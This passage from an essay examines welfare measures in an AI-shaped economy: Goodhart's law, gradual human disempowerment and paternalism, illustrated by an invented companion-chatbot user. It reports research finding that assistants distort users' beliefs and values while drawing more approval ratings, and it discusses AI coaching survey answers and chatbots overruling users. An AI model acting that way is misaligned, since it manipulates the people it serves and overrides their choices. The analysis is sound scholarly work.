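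The theory is still a conceptual proposal. Ruan leaves the mathematics and calibration for later work, and sets no weights or levels for the floors. Two evaluators could apply the theory conscientiously to the same chatbot and disagree about whether it creates value. Some of the theory's components, such as a society's shared capacity for reflection and moral concern, would be very hard to measure. Ruan accepts that no single score can represent that capacity.

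Ruan is willing to leave some comparisons undecided. If one option ranks first under every reasonable set of weights, evaluators can choose it with some confidence. Otherwise, they should report that the ranking is in dispute. In the income and company example, people who agreed that income should have a weight of at least 0.5 could say that 2035 was better without agreeing on the exact weight. If some of them thought 0.3 was reasonable, they would have no overall ranking and would have to argue about whether the extra income was worth the lost company.

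## Could an AI-shaped economy score well while its people are worse off?

Suppose AI assistants spread through a country within a few years, and its statisticians publish one indicator for each welfare standard. Suppose also that consumer surplus rises by £80, and that £60 of the rise comes from wants the assistants induced.

| Indicator | Standard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly consumer surplus per person | Preferences | £100 | £180 |
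| U-index (share of time when the strongest feeling is unpleasant) | Momentary feeling | 18% | 12% |
| Average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | Life satisfaction | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Share able to switch provider or manage without the assistant | Capability | 80% | 45% |
| Share with a close friend | Objective list | 85% | 75% |

An economist who measures welfare by people's current preferences will report a gain of 80 per cent. Leaving out the induced wants cuts the gain to 20 per cent, which may still be too high. Suppose people spend £30 a month on things the assistants led them to want, and would have paid nothing for those things before. Judged by their earlier wants, that £30 is a loss, so their surplus is £120 − £30 = £90, less than the £100 they had before the assistants arrived.

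The fall in the U-index means that someone awake for 16 hours spends almost an hour less each day in an unpleasant state, so a hedonist will call the assistants a success. The small rise in life satisfaction is worth £1,300 per person per year at the Treasury's price, which is more than the £960 of extra surplus. A finance minister could quote each figure in support of the other, but they aren't independent evidence if the same assistant influences what people buy and how they talk about their lives.

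By the capability standard, 35 of every 100 people have lost an option. That may not be a net loss, because the assistants have probably also enabled people to do new things, such as contest a fine or read a foreign newspaper, which the table doesn't count. Under a standard that lists both friendship and pleasure, we can't tell whether people are worse off overall without weighing the lost friends against the more pleasant hours.

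Some of this conflict comes from using averages. If ten people in every 100 lost their only close friend and became one point less satisfied, the average would still rise by 0.1, provided everyone else gained about 0.22 points. Publishing separate figures for people without close friends would help reveal such losses.

But the standards can also conflict over a single person. Suppose a man drifts away from his last close friend, prefers an AI assistant's company, feels better from day to day and rates his life more highly. He is better off judged by his preferences, feelings and life satisfaction, but worse off judged by a list of goods that includes friendship. More data about him won't resolve the conflict, because it is about what makes his life go well.

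### Better lives, new answers or new values?

Before choosing between standards, an economist needs to know what a change in each score means. Take a woman who rates her life by averaging her company and how easy her days are, with equal weights. At first they score 8 and 6, so she answers 7.0. An assistant then makes her days easier but leaves her with less company, and she answers 7.1. That answer could have come about in several ways:

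- **Real improvement:** her company is now 6 and her ease 8.2, which average 7.1.
- **Changed reporting:** her company is 6 and her ease 8, which still average 7.0, but she has picked up a more upbeat way of answering.
- **Changed values:** her company is 6 and her ease 8, but she now gives ease a weight of 0.55, which produces 7.1.

In the last case she can sincerely say her life has improved, since the earlier year scores only 6.9 by her new weights, although nothing has improved by her old ones.

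Calibration questions can detect a change in how people use the rating scale, but not a change in their values. To detect that, researchers could ask people every year to rate the same two imaginary lives, one sociable but inconvenient, the other easy but solitary. A change in how someone uses the scale moves both ratings but shouldn't change which life they rate higher. If people who used to prefer the sociable life start to prefer the easy one, their values have probably changed.

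A change in values isn't necessarily a mistake. The woman may have realised that her old friends exhausted her. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer one way to tell the difference. They call a value judgment inauthentic if it departs from the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. In their example, someone who cares about a forest discusses a plan to clear it with an AI assistant, and gives in to unconscious pressure to put economic needs first. The person's factual beliefs may all be true, but the judgment no longer reflects what matters to them.

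This criterion is hard to apply when an assistant has been around long enough to influence people's deeper principles too. One partial check is to tell people how the assistant influenced them and see whether they stand by their new view.

### How AI could corrupt each measure

The preference standard is the easiest to corrupt, and users' ratings of chatbots provide some evidence of this. Sharma and colleagues, a team that included two Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than usual.

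Companies often train assistants with a preference model that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the riskier answer. A company that trains on approval could therefore make its assistant worse for some users without intending to. The evidence has limits, since people who rate conversations may be unusual, and their high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. But some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

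Feelings are harder to fake because an assistant has to make people feel better. But it can lower the U-index without removing anything unpleasant. Suppose a clerk rates her frustration at 4 and her enjoyment at 3 during an hour of paperwork. If the assistant's jokes raise her enjoyment to 5, the hour no longer counts as unpleasant, although she is just as frustrated. A hedonist can reply that her extra enjoyment is real. The dispute is then about whether feeling is all that matters, as with the experience machine. Less defensibly, an assistant that also collected the ratings could ask people how they feel only when they seem cheerful.

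A life satisfaction score can rise because people come to want less. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, describe an "aspiration treadmill", on which two thirds or more of the benefit of a higher income wears off within about a year as people come to want more. An assistant that persuaded people to want less could have the opposite effect, raising their satisfaction without raising their income. Frey and Stutzer point out that a happiness score can't determine how to treat this kind of adaptation. If courts based compensation on lost happiness, an accident victim who adapted well would get less than one who didn't, for the same injury. Under the same rule, a company that automated people's jobs could owe them less if it supplied an assistant that helped them get used to the loss.

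Survey scores can also rise because someone coaches the respondents. A league table of British universities depends partly on the National Student Survey, in which students rate their courses. *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options* (Newman, 2008) reported that a Kingston University lecturer had advised students in 2008 to inflate their ratings, telling them that employers wouldn't want graduates of a university at the bottom of the table. In its *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008), Kingston University expressed regret and called it an isolated incident.

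A few months earlier, the funding council had told London Metropolitan University to investigate claims that one of its departments was pressuring students. *Probe ordered into 'manipulation'* (Attwood, 2008) reports that staff received a slide urging students to consider how their answers would affect the reputation of their award. Students and universities both stood to gain from a higher score, so neither had much reason to correct it. These cases came to light because the lecturer spoke to a whole class and the slide went to many staff. An AI assistant that coached people privately could reach far more of them and leave less evidence for journalists to find.

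Capability scores can rise when options exist only on paper. In the invented country, a regulator might require every assistant to have a cancel button and a way to export data. The official share of people able to switch could then return to 80 per cent, even if no other provider can use the exported file. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives an extreme example, in which an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. A better test than asking whether users have the right to switch would be to pay a random sample of them to try, and count how many succeed.

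AI can influence an objective list through the people who write it, even though nobody's wants or moods enter the score. Suppose 100 citizens meet to revise the list, and all prepare with the same assistant, which treats friendship as one source of companionship among several. They might sincerely agree to replace "has a close friend" with "has regular companionship", which would include companionship from the assistant. The dashboard would then show an indicator that had risen instead of one that had fallen by ten points.

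Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended what to do about them, without asking users to work out their own values. Assistants might influence public deliberation in a similar way, but this is a guess. The organisers could test it by giving some panels a different assistant, or none, and comparing the lists.

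### Goodhart's law and the happiness index

Even without AI, people can corrupt an indicator once they have a reason to. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. For example, suppose reported life satisfaction rises whenever mental health improves, and nobody gains from the satisfaction figure itself. A higher figure is then a fair sign of better mental health. Now suppose a ministry must raise the figure by 0.1 points. It could expand treatment for £400 per person, or spend £2 per person on an app that teaches people to give cheerful answers. If it chooses the app, the figure rises but mental health stays the same.

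This can happen without anyone lying. If a hundred agencies each try something and keep whatever raises the score, they will tend to keep easy ways of changing people's answers along with real improvements. AI would make this search much faster, because a system could test thousands of messages on different users and keep the ones that raised the score.

Frey and Stutzer argue that governments would manipulate a happiness index. In their model, a government that feels safe pursues some mixture of the public's happiness, politicians' private benefits and its party's ideology, while a government that might lose an election pursues votes. Neither goal is the same as making people happy. Once the public judges a government by a happiness index, the government gains from a higher number whether or not anyone is happier. If it can't alter the index, it can promote another one, since there are many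 ways to measure well-being. Citizens who know that their answers affect policy also have a reason to misreport how they feel.

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that nobody can trust a subjective well-being index once it becomes a policy goal. This prediction is based on incentives and seems too absolute, because how far a government can manipulate the index depends on who collects the data and who can check it. Frey and Stutzer's examples come from other statistics. Some governments lowered official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Countries seeking to join Europe's monetary union had to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP and their public debt below 60 per cent. Many of them, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks that were legal but defeated the purpose of the rules.

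Argentina's government went further and in 2007 began pressuring the country's traditionally independent statistics institute. Cision's *Argentina’s inflation deception*, an article by an economist, put official inflation at around 10 per cent, while supermarket prices collected online by MIT's Billion Prices Project implied about 25 per cent. At those rates, prices would rise by a third in three years by the official measure but almost double by the online one. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used online prices from October 2007 to March 2011 to check official inflation in five Latin American countries. Argentina published its official index until December 2015, when a new government suspended it (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016).

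*happiness and public policies fundamental issues* (2022) argues that material indicators such as national income are less open to distortion than a happiness index, and that constitutional safeguards can reduce but not eliminate the distortion. The Argentine case suggests that material indicators have this advantage mainly because outsiders can check them. Outsiders could still see prices on supermarket websites even if the government changed the published index.

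An independent pollster could provide a similar check on a government that altered its happiness figures, but that check would fail if an assistant had changed how people answer every survey. Each pollster would then honestly report the same misleading number, and their agreement would make it more convincing. Better checks on a happiness index would be measures that coached answers can't easily change, such as suicide rates or how people sleep.

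Frey and Stutzer want governments to publish several happiness indicators, with separate figures for regions and towns, for citizens and politicians to argue about. They don't want a return to maximising GDP. In *Happiness and Public Policy* (2019), Stutzer still rejected maximising a single total. Several indicators are harder to manipulate, but they also give a government more favourable figures to choose from.

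### Content, provided for and without influence

All the indicators in the invented country could be accurate and still miss people's loss of influence over how it is run. Suppose AI systems run its ministries, courts and largest companies well, and elections change very little. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Crime and corruption may fall, and public services may improve. Ministers formally decide, but they rely on AI systems to propose and draft legislation and to interpret existing law. Anyone reviewing the systems' decisions may need more AI to do it. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, the state treats people as a threat or an inconvenience, and they struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

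*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a lasting version, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. The loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A legal right to switch the systems off wouldn't count as one if nobody could run the country afterwards.

Whether these people are worse off depends on the standard. They feel fine and say they are satisfied. By the preference standard, they lose something only if they want influence, and they may have stopped wanting it. On Nussbaum's version of the capability approach, they are clearly worse off because they have lost control over their environment. Philosophers who use objective lists will disagree with each other, since Griffin's list includes autonomy and Fletcher's doesn't.

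*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and compares disempowered people to a "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that slaves were content and had food and shelter. The comparison is a good objection to treating contentment as a complete defence, but it doesn't show that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy. Readers have good reason to disbelieve slave owners about their slaves' happiness, and slavery involved violence and forced labour, which the comfortable country lacks. The strongest parallel is that even a slave who really was content would have remained at the owner's mercy.

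It therefore helps to separate welfare from control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) analyses control as setting and achieving goals, and notes that one group can have control while another has lost it. In the comfortable country, people achieve many of their private goals but no longer set the goals of their economy. If the owners of the AI companies still set those goals, the public has lost control to other people. One can object to that as unfair or undemocratic without claiming that anyone's life is going badly.

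The public's position is also insecure, which should worry even someone who cares only about how people feel. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-run states to rentier states, which get their money from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. A state that taxes AI companies no longer needs healthy, educated workers to fund it. If AI also runs the police and the army, the state doesn't need soldiers who might refuse an order, and it can stop protests before they start. A basic income would make people comfortable but leave them relying on a government that has little reason to keep paying it.

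A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people without influence rate their lives at 7.1, but each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the state permanently stops looking after them, which would reduce their satisfaction to 3. After 20 years, there is a one-in-three chance that this has happened, and their expected satisfaction is about 5.7. If they had kept their influence, they might have rated their lives at 7.0 and faced a yearly risk of only 0.2 per cent, so their expected satisfaction after 20 years would be about 6.8. Influence works like insurance here, and a survey of current satisfaction wouldn't reveal its loss until the state stopped looking after them.

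The risks are unknown and depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, institutions might still need people, who would then keep some bargaining power. But an interruption could also do great harm in a country where 55 per cent of people can't switch assistants or cope without one. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing workers with AI brings visible savings but weakens the human skills that complex systems still depend on. When a system fails, too few people may know how to repair it.

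### Measuring a loss of influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents people's effective influence as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but only as conceptual shorthand. The number doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has moderate influence or one where a small group has nearly all the influence.

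Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP as distinct from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would measure how much popular content people create and how common close relationships with AI are. In politics, the indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and how effectively democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

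Many of these figures measure how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection, noting that programmers who let AI write all their code may still be in charge of what it does. The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI and testing whether they can predict what it will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who picks the best of twenty images from a generator, even if both end up with a picture they like.

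It also suggests a test for officials who are supposed to supervise AI decisions. An examiner slips in decisions that the officials should reject and counts how many they catch. If a benefits office approves 90 out of 100 plainly wrong refusals, its human oversight is mostly a formality. One reader replied that the test would mainly catch expected kinds of failure and would miss officials who notice a problem but stay silent because they fear legal liability.

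For individuals, Sharma and colleagues' method has the advantage of already having been used on a large scale. But it covers single conversations, and mostly identifies a risk of disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. It also excludes dependence. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't lost any power on their definition, as long as her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values. By that reasoning, the fall from 80 to 45 per cent in the invented country might not count as disempowerment. That is a reasonable way to judge a conversation, but it doesn't account for what happens if the provider raises its price or shuts down.

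Influence over a whole society is the hardest part to measure. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they didn't investigate a person's ability to affect what other people can achieve, which is a large part of politics. A more direct approach would be to count how often policy changes after most citizens come to oppose it. Even this could mislead if the assistants influence public opinion, because citizens would rarely oppose what the government was doing, and a statistician couldn't tell whether policy had followed opinion or the reverse. Cases in which citizens wanted something the AI systems had advised against would be more informative.

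## What paternalism would each standard bring into AI governance?

Under any standard that doesn't defer to people's wants, an official can conclude that someone is worse off even though he got exactly what he wanted. Hayek expected economists to turn such conclusions into coercion. Whether that happens depends on who acts on the conclusion and how.

In an invented case, Martin, who is 45, pays £20 a month for a companion chatbot and talks to it for three hours every evening. Over a year, his loneliness rises from 2.0 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4. He has seen these scores, he is neither ill nor confused, and he doesn't want to stop.

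### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). Someone treats a person paternalistically if they

1. interfere with the person's liberty or autonomy,
2. do so without the person's consent, and
3. do so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's good.

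Martin's sister meets all three conditions for paternalism if she unplugs his router every evening to make him go out. A statistician who records Martin as lonely does not, because this doesn't interfere with anything he does. It is therefore possible to judge someone's welfare without interfering with their life.

As Dworkin recognises, the word "only" in the third condition is a problem because people usually act for several reasons. A regulator who restricted companion chatbots partly for their users' sake and partly because lonely people need more healthcare would fall outside the definition.

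The first condition is hard to apply to software, which can change what people decide without forbidding anything. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. Suppose a company makes its chatbot duller after 10 p.m. so that users go to bed. Under the broader definition this is paternalistic, even though users can carry on talking to the chatbot.

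Most AI regulation would restrict companies rather than users, but it can still be paternalistic. Dworkin gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who knowingly accept the risk. He calls this impure paternalism and distinguishes it from a ban on pollution, which protects people who never agreed to the harm.

It also matters whether the interference corrects someone's means or replaces their ends. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would force people to wear seatbelts only if they already care more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair to being safer. If Martin wants more friends and wrongly believes the chatbot is helping him make some, a weak paternalist could justify stepping in. If he prefers the chatbot to people, only a strong paternalist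 could justify it.

John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge shows a more limited kind of interference. Someone who can't warn him may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does. Dworkin calls this soft paternalism. A soft paternalist could require Martin's chatbot to show him his loneliness scores once and ask whether he wanted to continue, but could not interfere further if he said yes.

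### The case for leaving people to choose

People often make bad decisions, and Hausman (2018) grants in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* that a wise, well-informed and well-motivated older sibling could often make better ones for almost everyone. But governments and AI companies don't employ people like that. Research on people's errors also hasn't settled how much paternalism is justified. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes coercive paternalists who take it to support bans, libertarian paternalists who take it to support warnings and automatic enrolment, and antipaternalists who think it justifies much less.

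The economist Robert Sugden makes one of the most thorough cases for choice in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains that Sugden rejects the usual picture of an economist advising a government on what is best for everybody. He thinks economists should address each citizen and show her that a policy is in her own interests.

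His opportunity criterion compares the sets of options that people can choose from. One policy gives a person more opportunity than another if it gives her every option the other does, plus something she might conceivably want. It doesn't matter whether she wants it now or whether her preferences are stable. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, notes that this relies on a view of responsibility in which people identify with all their own actions, "past, present, and future".

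As with Sen's capability set, a company can't improve the result by changing what people want, so Martin's attachment to his chatbot doesn't count in the chatbot's favour. But the chatbot's launch does count as an improvement, whatever he later chose to do with it, because he could have ignored it.

The criterion also leaves most comparisons undecided. Suppose Martin could once spend an evening with friends or watching television, and the chatbot gives him a third option. The new set contains the old one, so he has more opportunity. If his friends then buy chatbots of their own and stop going out, he is left with television and the chatbot. Neither this set nor the original contains the other, so the criterion can't rank them. Fumagalli considers this a serious weakness.

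### Correcting preferences without replacing them

Economists who want to defer to people, but not to their mistakes, often appeal to informed preferences, an approach John Harsanyi prominently defended. An informed preference is one that a person would have without limits on their information, reasoning or self-control. If Martin would give up the chatbot once he fully understood its effects, his informed preference is to give it up, even if he says otherwise.

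Qizilbash (2020), in *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism*, finds the beginnings of modern paternalism in the informed-preference views of Mill and Harsanyi. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes how the danger of paternalism grows when philosophers try to deal with adaptive preferences. They set stricter conditions for a desire to count towards well-being, which gives officials more grounds for overriding people's actual desires.

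Sugden objects that economists who use corrected preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of psychological errors. Thoma restates this as a dilemma. If the corrected preferences are real mental states, it is implausible that everyone has them. If they are only what a person would want under other conditions, they may have little to do with what the person cares about now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to stop ignorant people from reading.

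She nonetheless defends a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. An economist using it first discards choices that are clearly mistakes, then judges one option better than another only if, in the remaining choices, the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

In the example below, Martin chooses between dinner with friends and an evening with the chatbot on three occasions.

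| When he chooses | His choice | Does the economist keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday morning, planning his week | Dinner | Yes |
| Thursday evening, after work | Chatbot | Yes |
| The next Thursday, after a false message that the dinner is off | Chatbot | No, because he was misinformed |

The two remaining choices conflict, so neither option is better for him by this method. Bernheim and Rangel leave the conflict unresolved. An economist who treated tiredness as a source of error would also discard his choice on the first Thursday, and would then conclude that dinner was better. How much weight his own choices get therefore depends on the person who decides which ones to discard.

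Thoma defends the method by distinguishing judgements about ends from judgements about means. People start from things they care about and work out which option best serves those ends, and they can get the second step wrong by their own standards. Correcting that kind of mistake is weak paternalism at most. But the defence takes people's ends as the starting point, so it can't help if the chatbot has changed what Martin cares about, since he may reason from his new ends without error.

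When a person's preferences change, his welfare could be judged by his earlier preferences or his later ones. The philosopher Voorhoeve finds significant drawbacks either way, and takes this as a reason to look for a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on satisfying preferences.

### Can deferring to purchases be paternalistic?

Haybron and Alexandrova (2013), in *Paternalism in economics*, argue that economists can be paternalistic even if they avoid all these corrections and simply go by what people buy. They say the standard methods of policy analysis often recommend "profoundly paternalistic policies", meaning policies that fail to defer to people's own view of their interests. Their target is minimalism, their term for a strict version of the preference standard that relies on choices instead of psychological evidence.

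To see how purchases could lead to such a policy, suppose a town council is considering closing its community centre. An economist finds that residents each spend £8 a month on AI companions and would pay only £3 to keep the centre open, while closing it would save each of them £5 in tax. She recommends closing it for the residents' benefit. Most of them say that knowing their neighbours matters more to a good life than a few pounds a month. The economist has replaced their idea of a good life with her own, in which the tax saving outweighs the centre because it is larger than the amount they would pay to keep it open.

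A defender of the preference standard could reply that what residents say is weak evidence, and that those who cared about the centre would offer more than £3 for it. That is sometimes right, but residents may offer little because they know the centre is worthless unless others use it, which is the problem Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok. They may also not think of neighbourliness as something to put a price on.

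In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) propose an alternative called pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that policymakers should promote whatever the people affected regard as good for them, which means pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle. They call these commitments "personal welfare values" and distinguish them from mere preferences. On their view, policymakers shouldn't assume any theory of well-being themselves, including the theory that it consists in satisfied preferences.

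Martin's £20 a month is evidence of a preference. If he also believes that a good life is one spent among people, his spending conflicts with his values, and pragmatic subjectivists would go by his values. If he values solitude, they would not intervene. This standard probably comes closer to respecting people's judgement than judging their welfare by their purchases or by a fixed list. But it doesn't protect Martin if a year of conversation has changed his values as well, and it requires governments to find out what millions of people value.

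### Overriding people for the sake of their happiness

The experiments on Facebook left open whether people who would be happier without it were making a mistake. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, examined a case that forecasting errors can't explain. They asked people which option in pairs of imaginary options they would choose, and which they expected to give them greater well-being.

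In one scenario, Benjamin and colleagues offered two jobs that were otherwise almost identical. One paid $80,000 a year for reasonable hours and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep on an average work night. The other paid $140,000 but required unusual hours. Someone who takes the second job after saying that the first would make her happier understands her own happiness but wants something else more.

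People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but Benjamin and colleagues also found systematic reversals. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness, and social status helped explain their choices even when expected well-being was held constant.

No single percentage could describe how often people do this, because the rate depends on the choices they are given. A survey about choices between money and sleep will produce more reversals than one about ice cream flavours. The choices were also hypothetical, and some people who say they would take the $140,000 might not. Even so, the pattern suggests that maximising happiness would do more than correct people's errors. An official who steered the woman into the quieter job for the sake of her happiness would be overriding her ends, which is strong paternalism.

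The four expectations don't all deserve the same deference in an AI-shaped economy. A company could easily inflate people's desire for status, but it is harder to believe that a company manufactured a parent's wish for a happy family. An official who used this distinction to decide which desires to respect would no longer be applying the happiness standard.

Life satisfaction is a less intrusive standard than momentary feeling here, because the woman might well rate her life more highly in the better-paid job. But a government that maximised average life satisfaction could still override her when she knowingly chose a life she would rate lower, perhaps to help her children.

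Libertarian paternalists defend their nudges by saying they help people achieve what is best for them by their own judgement. Fabian and Pykett (2021) argue that this defence is inappropriate for policies aimed at well-being. A reminder to save for retirement helps someone who already wants to save, but a nudge towards the $80,000 job doesn't help someone who wants the other job. Fabian and Pykett prefer "boosts", which strengthen people's ability to make their own decisions. In Martin's case, a boost might be a short course on how companion chatbots keep people talking, after which he could still go straight back to his chatbot.

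### Protecting an option that someone wants to give up

The capability approach requires only that people have certain options, which they are free to decline. It therefore seems to avoid paternalism, except when someone wants to give up an option for good.

Some ways of protecting Martin's options don't interfere with his choices. If the council pays for a weekly dinner, he has a chance to make friends there even if he never attends. If the law lets him cancel his chatbot subscription at any time, he doesn't have to cancel. But suppose the company offers him a lifetime subscription at half price if he gives up the right to cancel, and he wants to accept. A law that doesn't let him give up that right stops him from making a bargain he prefers.

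If the law's only purpose is to protect him, it meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. The best defence is Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery, which Dworkin describes as restricting someone's autonomy now to preserve it later. Sugden's view also offers some support, since he thinks people have an interest in being able to satisfy any preferences they might come to have. The defence weakens as the stakes fall, and ten years with an unwanted subscription is far less serious than slavery.

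London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a formal account of what an AI system may do to a person's options. They start from Sen's capability set, Q, which contains every combination of functionings the person could achieve. Q* is the subset of Q in which the person is above a minimum level on every basic capability. They take the basic capabilities from Nussbaum's list. M is the set of lives that are best by the person's own considered values, v.

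Those values can have several dimensions that don't reduce to a single number. A life belongs to M if no other available life is at least as good on every dimension and better on one. Suppose Martin cares about friendship and writing, and could lead one of three lives:

| Life | Friendship | Writing | In M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| Balanced | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Distracted | 4 | 6 | No, because "balanced" is better on both |

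London and Heidari then set two conditions for a morally permissible interaction, writing Q′ and Q*′ for the person's options afterwards. The first is that

Q*′ ≠ ∅

which means that the person must still have at least one way to live above every minimum. The second is that for every life b in M, the person must still be able to lead some life b′ that is at least as good on every dimension:

v(b′) ≥ v(b)

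The chatbot violates the second condition if it leaves Martin unable to lead the sociable life, because neither of the other two lives offers as much friendship. Losing the distracted life would not harm him.

Now suppose the chatbot first persuades Martin that friendship doesn't matter. By his new values, only writing counts, and the balanced life is the best one available. Losing the sociable life would then not violate the second condition. The first condition might still protect him, but only if he fell below the minimum for affiliation, which doesn't depend on his values. London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them for later work, which is a large omission for companion chatbots.

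They don't think people must use the capabilities that society guarantees them. Someone who could take time off but works long hours because she loves her job has chosen to live below a minimum, and forcing her to rest would fail to respect her plans. If her employer gives her no choice, she has been wronged. The same distinction applies to Martin. If he could still make friends but prefers not to, his solitude is his own business. But it is no longer a choice if, after several years, he has forgotten how to make friends or has nobody left to meet.

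### When may an AI system overrule its user?

London and Heidari borrow an example of justified paternalism from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown, but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto the downtown train, and the other drags him off it. London and Heidari think that she is right to do so because of four facts:

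- She knows what he would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
- He is ignorant of something that would change his choice.
- She can't tell him in time.
- The burden of being dragged off doesn't outweigh the risk of going the wrong way.

If any of these is missing, the interference is unjustified. For instance, injuring him or stopping the whole train would have been disproportionate.

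Suppose the company behind Martin's chatbot makes it end every conversation after an hour because his loneliness scores are rising. The company may not know what he would choose on reflection. He isn't ignorant, because he has seen the scores. Most importantly, the company could have explained its concern to him. There is no time to explain on a subway platform, but a companion chatbot spends hours each day talking with its user, so the third condition will rule out nearly all paternalism by chatbots, except in emergencies.

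London and Heidari allow AI systems to enforce limits that people set for themselves. They mention software that stops people from sending messages while drunk, and software that protects older people from scams by blocking suspicious calls or gift card purchases. The user sets up the restriction in a calm moment, and it is limited in duration and extent. Such restrictions hardly meet Dworkin's second condition for paternalism, because the user has consented to them.

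They emphasise that their argument isn't a reason to design paternalistic AI systems, because a system is likely to be overconfident about what its user values and would often restrict people based on a mistaken idea of their good. In a common version, a relative worried about an elderly parent installs a monitoring system that reports what the parent does. If the parent values privacy over safety, the system serves the relative's idea of a good life.

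### Who may decide what goes on a list?

A government that uses an objective list takes a position on what is good for people, and some citizens will disagree with it. Many liberals think a state should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Haybron and Tiberius propose a version of this neutrality that rules out basing policy on any official theory of well-being.

One reply is that a list can be short and general enough for almost everyone to accept. London and Heidari justify their minimums this way. They argue that people want very different lives but all have an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of their own, and that they need health, education and some control over their surroundings to do it. This argument works well for a minimum set of basic capabilities, but it can't justify listing friendship as good for somebody who has thought about it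 and prefers to be alone.

Neutrality is also hard to achieve. Libertarian paternalists argue that somebody has to decide how to present options, and that any arrangement makes some choices more likely than others. A cafeteria must put some food at eye level. A companion chatbot must likewise respond somehow when a user mentions a dinner invitation, whether by encouraging him to go, changing the subject or sounding disappointed. If the government doesn't set rules for this, the company will decide. But having to choose doesn't justify any particular choice, and the company could ask its users what they want.

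Sen and Sunstein both look to democratic deliberation to deal with adapted preferences. People can learn from a public debate that they have been expecting too little, and the debate gives a list some authority that a committee of experts lacks, but it doesn't guarantee that each person consents. If 70 of 100 citizens vote to put close friendship on the list, the other 30 live under a standard they rejected.

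The 30 have little to complain about if the government publishes the share of people with a close friend, but they have a strong case if it taxes solitary hobbies. If the list includes autonomy, the government also has a reason to hold back, because interfering with someone counts as a loss to weigh against whatever the interference achieves. Dworkin quotes Mill's view that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode".

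### One lonely man and five uses of a standard

The same finding, that Martin and people like him have become lonelier, could enter AI governance in at least five ways, which differ greatly in how far they override him.

| Use | What happens | Whose judgement it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | A report records more loneliness among companion users | Nobody's choices, though perhaps Martin's own description of his life |
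| Policy appraisal | The government funds social clubs | Taxpayers who think the money would be better spent otherwise |
| Trigger for regulation | The company must remove a feature | Every adult who wanted the feature |
| Developer's product target | The company trains the chatbot to reduce loneliness | Users who didn't ask for this, often without their knowledge |
| AI system's own objective | The chatbot decides how to make Martin less lonely | Martin's, in each conversation |

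**Published statistics.** Martin reports his own loneliness score, so publishing it mostly respects his judgement. A list-based indicator might not, because if the survey asks whether he has a close friend and he names the chatbot, the statisticians have to decide whether to accept his answer, though their decision doesn't stop him from talking to it.

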